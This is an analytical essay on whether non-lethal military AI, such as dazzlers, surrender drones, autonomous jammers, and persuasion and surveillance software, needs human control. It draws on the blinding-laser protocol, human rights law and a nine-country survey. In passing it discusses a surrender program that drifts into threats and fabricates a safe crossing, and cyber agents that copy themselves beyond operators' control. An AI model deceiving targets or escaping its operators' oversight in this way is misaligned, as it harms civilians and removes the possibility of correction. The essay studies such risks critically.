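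Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes the arguments that states and campaigners used. The ICRC showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and delegates called blinding lasers inhumane. The ICRC also warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists. Its experts thought rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most, which gave those countries a selfish reason to agree. Sweden believed that existing law already prohibited blinding, but argued that a general principle is not enough to settle whether a new weapon is legal.

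These are the reasons diplomats gave in public, collected by an organisation that had campaigned for the ban. The Pentagon's change of policy may have mattered more than any of them, because the conference was likely to work by consensus.

Human Rights Watch wants states to follow the model of the laser ban for autonomous weapons, and argues that the revolutionary character of these weapons makes a ban more urgent. Crootof, in a response to the paper, objects that it does not consider how that character affects states' willingness to give the weapons up. Crootof lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as a narrow scope and the availability of other means to the same end. The laser ban met many of them, but Crootof thinks autonomous weapons clearly meet only one, an active campaign. The objection is sound, because the urgency of a ban does not show that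 states will agree to it.

### An injury, a device and a test of design

Negotiators could write a short rule partly because doctors can examine a blinded eye, but the negotiators still had trouble defining blindness. The usual scale measures blurred vision, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. A leading eye specialist advised them to describe what the victim can no longer do, but several delegations insisted on a number. The negotiators accepted the imperfect measure and included both in Article 4, which requires a "seriously disabling" loss with no prospect of recovery and gives a figure of 20/200, which means seeing at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200.

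An expert can also test a laser for power and range. Norinco had even described its laser's purpose in a sales leaflet.

The protocol judges the weapon by its design because Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a range-finder would face war crimes charges. The French delegation understood the test's wording, "specifically designed", to mean designed exclusively to blind, and the British preferred "primarily". The Americans said the phrase covered a laser with blinding as only one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write that meaning into the text. Otherwise a manufacturer might have escaped the ban by giving its laser a second use.

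### Devices that deter or disable people

A test based on a weapon's design works less well for the word "non-lethal", which describes the result its designer hoped for. The United Nations (2019), in an advance version of its guidance for police, uses "less-lethal" instead because any weapon can kill. The term covers weapons that are less likely than firearms to cause death or serious injury. A weapon's effects depend heavily on distance, surroundings and who is hit.

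| Device | Intended effect | How it can cause serious harm | Limit in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dazzler | Warn or stop a driver | Permanent blindness, a crash | Range-finder, automatic cut-off or lower power |
| Acoustic device | Warn people or drive them back | Burst eardrums, deafness, harm to bystanders | Loudness limit and minimum distance, set in advance |
| Electric-shock weapon | Make muscles contract | A fall from a height, heart problems | Automatic cut-off, often after five seconds |
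| Plastic or rubber bullet | Stop a violent person | Skull fracture, blindness, death | Accuracy to within 10 centimetres, no automatic fire |

Machines can enforce some of these limits better than people can. A laser that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one, and a range-finder can cut the power faster than a frightened soldier can. Software is less suited to deciding whom to dazzle. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at 60 kilometres an hour and the driver has not seen the sign. A dazzler could work as designed and still send the car into a queue of pedestrians. At that speed the car takes 12 seconds to cover 200 metres, which gives a soldier watching on a screen some time to assess the car before approving the flash.

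Companies have built or advertised several robots with less-lethal weapons. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017) describes an American patrol robot called SCOUT, which disabled an intruder with pepper spray at an Air Force display in 2004 after he ignored a controller's commands. The maker of another robot, RiotBot, marketed it for riots and prisons and said it could fire 700 pepper-filled plastic balls a minute. This sales claim doesn't show that the robot was ever used, but firing at that rate would be hard to reconcile with the guidance against automatic fire.

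The evidence from the West Bank is better. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Israel had installed turrets that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at two places where Palestinians often protest. Software helped track targets, but soldiers operated the turrets remotely. None of these cases is a confirmed example of a machine choosing a person and using less-lethal force without human approval.

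### What human rights law asks before force is used

Human rights law governs the use of force in policing, including when soldiers do the policing. Under United Nations guidance, officials may use force only if no reasonable alternative seems available at the time, and only as much as they need. They may not use force likely to cause moderate injury just to make a passive person obey. The guidance also calls for "an appropriate measure of human control", partly because using force from a distance leaves less chance to assess a situation and resolve it peacefully. It allows autonomous devices only if their normal use is certain to comply with the law.

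Under Brehm's stricter standard, a person must be actively engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. A soldier in combat can be a lawful target because of the army he belongs to, but force in policing has to be justified by what the particular person is doing. The European Court of Human Rights applied this strictly in cases from the buffer zone in Cyprus, where it did not accept that troops could shoot someone merely for being there illegally, ignoring a warning or wearing an enemy uniform. In another case, a Turkish boy lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post. The court found that a fence and warning signs had not been enough to protect him.

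Those cases concerned guns and mines, but Brehm argues that pepper spray requires the same kind of individual control. The argument is convincing because the lawfulness of less-lethal force also depends on the individual it is used against. An electric shock that is proportionate against a man with a knife may be unlawful against a confused patient with heart disease. Even a robot that only blocks someone's path restricts their freedom of movement and may be detaining them.

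A guard can give approval from behind a wall, and a robot that keeps guards out of danger removes one of the main justifications for shooting. This weakens an objection a commander might raise, that requiring approval will push guards back to their rifles.

### Machines that intimidate people or take prisoners

Under the United Nations guidance, pointing a weapon at someone and threatening to fire unless they obey is a use of force. In policing, an armed drone that hovers over a man until he goes home may therefore be using force on him, even if it never fires. He may be unable to tell whether it is armed.

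In Gaza, remote-controlled weapons have intimidated people by killing some of them. Brehm cites reports that Israel linked remote-controlled machine guns, ground sensors and drones along the border, and allegations that its forces could shoot anyone who entered certain zones. These zones had no fences or clear markings on the Gaza side. In 2025, soldiers told +972 Magazine that units used commercial drones to drop grenades on Palestinians so that others would learn not to return to cleared areas. The soldiers spoke anonymously, and people flew the drones manually. If the main purpose was to frighten civilians, the ban on terrorising them would apply whether or not a person flew the drones.

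Taking prisoners is a more hopeful use, and there are many examples from the war in Ukraine. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled his surrender to a Ukrainian drone and followed it across the battlefield. This was filmed, and he later confirmed the story to the Wall Street Journal. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reported in June 2026 that a Russian drone had guided a Ukrainian soldier to surrender. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal described a ground robot that helped capture Russians the previous winter.

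Much larger captures may now be possible. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine dropped robots behind Russian lines and sent in armoured vehicles packed with explosives. Kyiv says it took more than 250 prisoners in the operation. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) describes the robots as remote-controlled, so people could presumably see and accept the surrenders.

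That might not be true of later machines. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. If robots like these chose their own targets, a Russian soldier trying to surrender would depend on software to recognise the attempt. He might raise his hands, wave a shirt or, if badly wounded, only drop his rifle. Brehm cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that recognising surrender means interpreting intentions, and that armies should therefore keep such weapons on a "tight leash".

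After a surrender, the captor must still treat the prisoner's wounds and know whether the route to the rear is mined. Additional Protocol I requires forces to release prisoners they cannot evacuate and to take feasible precautions for their safety. In a war between states, the law allows an army to intern enemy soldiers as a group, so Brehm accepts that a machine could in theory detain them. Interning civilians generally requires an individual decision, so a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians should not detain either.

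### Autonomous jamming

A jammer transmits radio noise so that a receiver cannot pick up its intended signal. Because it acts on equipment, it resembles the lasers that the protocol allows armies to use against sensors. The American directive exempts it from the senior review for a similar reason.

The case for letting a jammer react without approval is strong. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and may change frequency many times on the way. A soldier could not select each new frequency, especially if several drones came at once. Jamming one drone's radio link by mistake also usually does little lasting damage.

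However, jamming can affect civilians far from the fighting. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference with satellite navigation forced two of its aircraft to turn back. Estonian officials blamed Russia. Nobody was hurt, and no public evidence suggests that the source was autonomous.

An autonomous jammer may also move into frequencies nobody meant it to block. If one is protecting an ammunition depot and the enemy's drones switch to the mobile phone network, the jammer could follow them and prevent a woman in the next village from calling an ambulance for her husband. An officer doesn't need to approve every change of frequency, but someone should decide beforehand whether the jammer can block phones at all.

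An officer can set the permitted frequencies, power, area and duration in advance, and engineers can measure how far a transmitter reaches. The jammer could block drone frequencies by itself but need approval before jamming those used for phones, aircraft or distress calls. An enemy would then have a reason to use those protected frequencies, so a complete ban on jamming them would be unrealistic. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecoms, already takes a middle course. States may run military radio as they wish, but should observe the rules on distress and harmful interference as far as possible.

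### How far the laser rule fits persuasion and surveillance

Doctors cannot grade the harm done by persuasion as they can grade damage to a retina. One mother may ignore a threatening message that leaves another unable to sleep for months. People under surveillance lose their privacy even if they never learn of it. Negotiators could avoid this problem by prohibiting a recognisable act, such as offering safe passage that nobody has arranged, rather than a degree of harm.

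The lack of a distinctive device is a bigger obstacle. An army can use the same language model to translate orders and to threaten soldiers' families. It can search the same archive for a kidnapped soldier and for a man whose debts make him easy to blackmail. The purpose may appear only in instructions that an officer can rewrite in a minute, so inspectors would need to see those instructions and the records of what the software did. The laser protocol has no inspections either, but blinding lasers were less useful to armies than propaganda and surveillance are, so states had less reason to cheat.

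A ban based on design could still cover a program built to terrorise relatives or find material for blackmail. It would miss the surrender program that drifted from promises to threats, because no one designed it to do that. Under Crootof's conditions, a general ban on automated persuasion or surveillance is unlikely to succeed, because armies already rely on both and have no alternative comparable to the dazzler.

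Article 2 of the protocol is a better model for these systems than the ban itself. It keeps a useful technology lawful but requires precautions against one serious harm, whatever the system was designed for. A similar article could require armies that use persuasion programs to take all feasible precautions against luring civilians into danger, including checking every offer of safe passage. For surveillance, it could require precautions against wrongful detention, though that would not settle whether an army may record a whole city's calls. Commanders would argue over what is "feasible", as they already do when they verify targets, but a prosecutor or an inspector would not have to prove what the software was for.

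## Which reasons for human control depend on killing

A rule requiring armies to take precautions with persuasion or surveillance programs would restrict systems they find useful, so it needs a justification. The usual arguments for human control come from the debate on weapons, where someone may die. The table shows how well the five most common arguments apply when no one is expected to die.

| Reason for human control | Influence | Surveillance | Cyber operations |
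|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity of the person targeted | Weakens | Holds only for decisions about one person | Fails |
| Gap in responsibility | Holds | Weakens | Holds |
| Unpredictability | Holds | Weakens | Holds |
| Escalation | Weakens | Mostly fails | Holds |
| A person who can refuse | Weakens | Holds | Holds if the operator can see who is affected |

### Dignity and responsibility

Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, objected to "death by algorithm". He argued that a machine cannot value a human life, so the person it targets becomes an object to destroy and has nobody to appeal to. On this view, even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would wrong the people it killed.

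Much of the dignity argument's force comes from the finality of death. A mother who receives a machine-written appeal can ignore it. If the appeal manipulates her, it wrongs her, but so would the same letter from an officer. The argument doesn't apply when the target is a server, which has no dignity to violate. In surveillance, adding a person can make the intrusion worse, since many people would rather have software scan their calls than have a stranger listen to them. The argument is strong again when a machine picks out one man for arrest, because he can reasonably want a person to hear his explanation.

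An article in Defense One (2015) objects that dignity is a vague idea and that people happily trade it for security, as when they let airport staff search them. The first point is fair, but airline passengers know about the search and can decide not to fly, whereas people in an occupied city cannot opt out of having their calls recorded.

The argument about responsibility depends much less on killing. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that using a weapon violates a basic requirement of responsibility in war if the weapon is not a moral agent and no person can justly answer for what it does. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) links control to responsibility for a system's outcomes in general. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish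 and colleagues, 2021) lists human moral responsibility and meaningful human control among five principles for all defence AI.

The gap is easy to see in the surrender campaign. The officer did not foresee that his program would make up a safe crossing, and the engineer who built the program had never heard of the brigade. The gap is narrower when an army records a whole city's calls, because someone ordered the recording and the system is doing what they wanted.

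A critic could reply that the state remains responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is to blame, and that for lesser harms an apology and compensation matter more than finding a culprit. That is reasonable if the victims know which state harmed them. The philosopher Seumas Miller points out in *Cognitive Warfare: An Ethical Analysis* (2023) that hostile influence campaigns are often very hard to trace, or even to distinguish from ordinary citizens talking about politics. A guilty government can then credibly deny involvement, and the only person ever held accountable for the harm may be an officer who answers to his own superiors.

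### Unpredictability and escalation

Unpredictability is a good reason to control any system that changes its methods as it works, which includes many influence programs and cyber agents. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that military ethicists have concentrated on physical lethal weapons and paid too little attention to losing control of a system. This neglect is surprising, because a drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, while an agent that copies itself may not stop. Unpredictability is a weaker reason to control a program that records every call, because such a program is much more predictable and does most of its harm when it works as intended.

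People are unpredictable too, and engineers can make a machine's behaviour more predictable with tests and fixed limits. This is a strong objection to relying on a tired supervisor, but a weaker one to human control as a whole, since someone still has to choose the limits.

The worry about escalation applies best to cyber operations. When one disables a hospital's computers, the enemy cannot tell whether anyone intended it. Persuasion is less likely to start a war. Miller judges that cognitive warfare has so far stayed below the threshold of war, and that states often wage it covertly to harm an adversary without provoking a war, though he allows that psychological or institutional harm could in theory become serious enough to justify one. Governments expect to be spied on, and better information can calm a crisis by showing that the other side is not preparing to attack.

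Leaders also escalate conflicts, often on purpose, so keeping a person in charge does not guarantee restraint. But when a leader escalates deliberately, the enemy at least learns something true about the leader's intentions, which it does not learn from a system's malfunction.

### The freedom to refuse

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue for human control even assuming that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. The law of war permits soldiers to kill legitimate targets but never obliges them to. Their best-known example is George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War did not shoot at an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers, whereas a machine built to strike every lawful target would have fired.

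For Shany and Shereshevsky, what matters is that Orwell could have done otherwise, whatever his motive. This freedom preserves the attacker's agency and gives the person in his sights hope. Without it, they warn, armies might always use all permissible force against every legitimate target.

Heller (2023), the leading critic of arguments that rest on human qualities such as compassion, replies that anyone who counts the soldier who shows mercy must also count the soldier who murders a civilian. Shany and Shereshevsky largely avoid this objection by relying on choice itself instead of compassion, but protecting a choice made on a whim seems hard to justify if it leads to extra deaths. They accept that other considerations could override their argument if machines greatly reduced suffering. Their argument would also weaken if engineers could build machines that sometimes hold fire.

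When nobody's life is at stake, the part of the argument about the target's hope mostly stops applying, because a person who reads a message still decides what to do about it. The part about the attacker's restraint still applies, and in one respect it is stronger, because the law forbids so little persuasion and intelligence collection. A machine that did everything the law allows would do far more than people ever did. Armies, for example, did not listen to every call in a city, partly because they had too few people to listen.

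People who do the work can also object to it or talk about it later. The former soldiers who described Unit 8200's search for blackmail material knew about it from serving there. *Ethical principles*, from the Australian university UNSW, observes that people who run information campaigns must often be deeply manipulative, beyond what ordinary soldiers normally have to do. That is a reason to spare them the work by automating it, but also a reason to keep someone there who might balk at an order.

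*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience, and whether anyone should build it if it cannot. The same question arises for a cyber agent that might erase a country's pension records. An operator who could see what the records were might refuse to erase them, even if his government considered the deletion lawful, but he cannot refuse if he has lost contact with the agent.

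Shany and Shereshevsky ask for less than this might suggest. They do not extend their argument to decision-support systems, because a soldier who can formally reject a recommendation still has a choice, even under heavy pressure to accept it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would pass that test. A single officer who could cancel a whole influence campaign would probably pass it too, even without reading any of the messages.

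### Harms that an officer may leave out

Other reasons for control apply mainly to non-lethal systems. Miller sorts the harms of conflict into four kinds:

- physical or psychological harm to people, including deception or manipulation meant to undermine their "self-mastery";
- damage to buildings, computer hardware and other objects, and to the natural environment that people depend on;
- "soft damage" to software and data;
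- institutional harm, such as a security agency losing its secrets or voters losing trust in elections.

Miller thinks cognitive warfare mainly causes psychological and institutional harm, which mostly falls outside the proportionality rule. An officer could therefore weigh everything the rule requires and still leave out most of the harm an influence campaign is designed to cause.

**Freedom of thought.** Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, states may suspend the right to privacy but not this protection. The Covenant does not specify when persuasion becomes interference with thought. Miller's idea of self-mastery suggests a possible test. A program would fail if it searched each reader's posts for grief or debt and used what it found to stop her from thinking clearly.

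The test would not cover all effective persuasion. In experiments, models persuaded people best by giving them facts, which hardly violates anyone's freedom of thought. A person who manipulates others violates this right just as a program does, so the right supports a ban on certain techniques more directly than it supports human control. Human control matters because a program that adapts may discover a banned technique by itself.

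Non-lethal systems can spread harm thinly across many people. Suppose a program sends fake evacuation notices to two million phones. Nearly everyone dismisses them, but one recipient in 10,000 later ignores a genuine warning. That puts 200 people in danger, and none of them could prove that the program was the cause. An officer who checked each notice separately would see only a trivial risk, so somebody has to be accountable for the total harm.

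Politicians and advertisers also mislead millions of people slightly without an officer approving their messages, but they face voters, courts or regulators in the country where they do it. An army that deceives a foreign population usually isn't accountable to that country's voters, courts or regulators.

**Victims may never find out.** Miller distinguishes a public broadcast, whose audience knows who is speaking and that others are hearing the same thing, from messages that software tailors to individuals. Millions of people may receive tailored messages without knowing that they came from one source. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, relatives, journalists and UN investigators could ask what had happened. But a man whose phone records put him on a list of potential informants may never know that the list exists, so he cannot correct a mistake in it.

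Secret surveillance can do harm even when its target is unaware of it. A man's file may lead to his arrest five years later, and people who suspect surveillance begin to watch what they say. Complaints will not reveal the army's mistakes, so the army needs to check for them itself and keep records. But its officers have an interest in keeping the program secret, so the need for checks supports having an outside inspector at least as much as it supports having a person in the loop.

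The harm done by a loss of public trust depends on which institution loses it. Miller argues that in a just war it may be permissible to deceive even blameless civilians, for example to undermine their confidence that their own army will win. Miller's conditions are that the deception works, that no less harmful means is available, and that the harm is not disproportionate to the military aim. A campaign that made people distrust ambulances would be much harder to justify.

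Human propagandists have always damaged trust, and Miller's conditions would apply to them as well. Someone has to judge whether an operation meets those conditions, but humanitarian law does not require anyone to make that judgement about a message.

### What people in nine countries accept

Most surveys of public opinion on military AI have focused on lethal weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compares lethal and non-lethal uses. For the study, Ipsos interviewed 9,000 internet users aged 18 or over online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all the interviews took place before the strike on Minab.

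Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three uses were lethal and three were non-lethal, and each group covered three levels of automation. The scores below are simple averages of the nine national means.

| Level of automation | Non-lethal use | Score | Lethal use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | Identifying targets for future air strikes | 5.05 |
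| Person in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 5.15 | Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 |

Moving from decision support to full autonomy lowered approval by about 0.17 points for non-lethal uses and 0.54 points for lethal ones. The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six in all nine countries, but its average approval fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

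The difference between the jamming drones and the autonomous lethal system was largest in the United Kingdom, where they scored 4.71 and 3.89, and smallest in Taiwan, where they scored 5.36 and 5.06. Chinese respondents rated the jamming drones highest of all six uses. Overall support varied more between individuals than between countries, which accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. The researchers advise treating comparisons of national averages as approximate.

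General optimism about AI predicted support best. People who were one standard deviation more optimistic about its benefits rated the six uses 0.63 points higher on average, with other attitudes, age, sex and education held constant. Greater willingness to use military force added 0.23 points. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated the autonomous lethal system 0.17 points lower but were very slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses, so their objection does not seem to extend to military autonomy in general.

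The main comparison is imperfect because the questions described the lethal system, but not the jamming drones, as acting "without human intervention". Some respondents may have assumed that a soldier was supervising the drones, so the survey may understate how much people care about human control of non-lethal systems.

The non-lethal uses in the survey were also fairly easy to accept. None involved deceiving civilians, recording a population's calls or hacking a hospital's supplier, and one helped people escape. The survey therefore provides no evidence that people would accept an unsupervised program that writes to soldiers' families.

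Many respondents answered "cannot assess", with shares ranging from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France, and 1,097 people rated none of the six uses. Older people, women, people with less education and people opposed to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in that group. Some answers are hard to reconcile. Taiwanese respondents gave an average of 5.71 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but rated a system that does this at 5.06. The questionnaire called it a "defence system", which may have raised its rating.

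Based on such a survey, governments could expect public support for limits on autonomous killing and, for now, little public pressure to control jammers. Public opinion may also have some legal relevance, because the Martens clause, a provision in the treaties on the law of war, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where specific rules are missing. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the clause a possible basis for requiring human control of weapons, but note that its scope is contested.

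The survey cannot show what the rules ought to be. Its questions described systems aimed at an "enemy", so most respondents probably imagined themselves as the people being protected. The sample left out Ukraine and Israel, and the survey did not ask people in the West Bank whether an army should train a language model on their calls. Even if large majorities in all nine countries approved, that would not mean the people under surveillance had consented. Rights to privacy and freedom of thought exist partly to protect people when a majority is willing to sacrifice their interests.

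### Whether control could cost lives

Opponents of new rules can also make a moral argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that insisting on human control of autonomous weapons might preserve "moral purity" while allowing more harm. The argument is stronger for systems that don't kill, because the alternative to sending enemy troops a message urging them to surrender may be to shell them.

Suppose an unsupervised program persuades 40 enemy soldiers a week to surrender, but only 10 when an officer has to approve every message. The other 30 stay in their trenches. If one in ten of them dies that week, the approval rule has led to three deaths, perhaps to prevent a few cruel messages. Intelligence collection can also save lives, for example when another hour of drone footage shows that a supposed barracks is full of children.

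Strict control of non-lethal systems could also push states back towards force. If a commander can get approval to bomb a headquarters in an hour but needs a week to get approval to hack its power supply, he will probably bomb it. A government worried about this could require that approval for a non-lethal operation take no longer than approval for the strike it would replace.

The figures in the surrender example are invented, and nobody has real ones. An unsupervised program might persuade fewer soldiers to surrender if its false promises made them distrust every offer. Miller also warns that non-kinetic measures can have lethal effects, most obviously when propaganda incites violence. Intelligence collection does not always reduce killing either, because software that finds targets faster gives an army more targets to strike.

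The argument also holds only if the non-lethal operation replaces a violent one, which it often doesn't. Nobody was going to bomb the Americans who followed fake Iranian accounts, or most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded. These operations are cheap and easy to deny, so states can use them against people they would never have attacked, and in those cases saving lives cannot justify leaving the operations uncontrolled.

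The argument is most convincing for operations against enemy forces during a war, and mainly as an objection to requiring a person to approve each message. It is much weaker against limits that an officer can set in a few minutes, such as an end date, a list of permitted recipients and a hold on any message that tells someone where to go. A surrender campaign with those limits could still reach every soldier in the brigade tonight.
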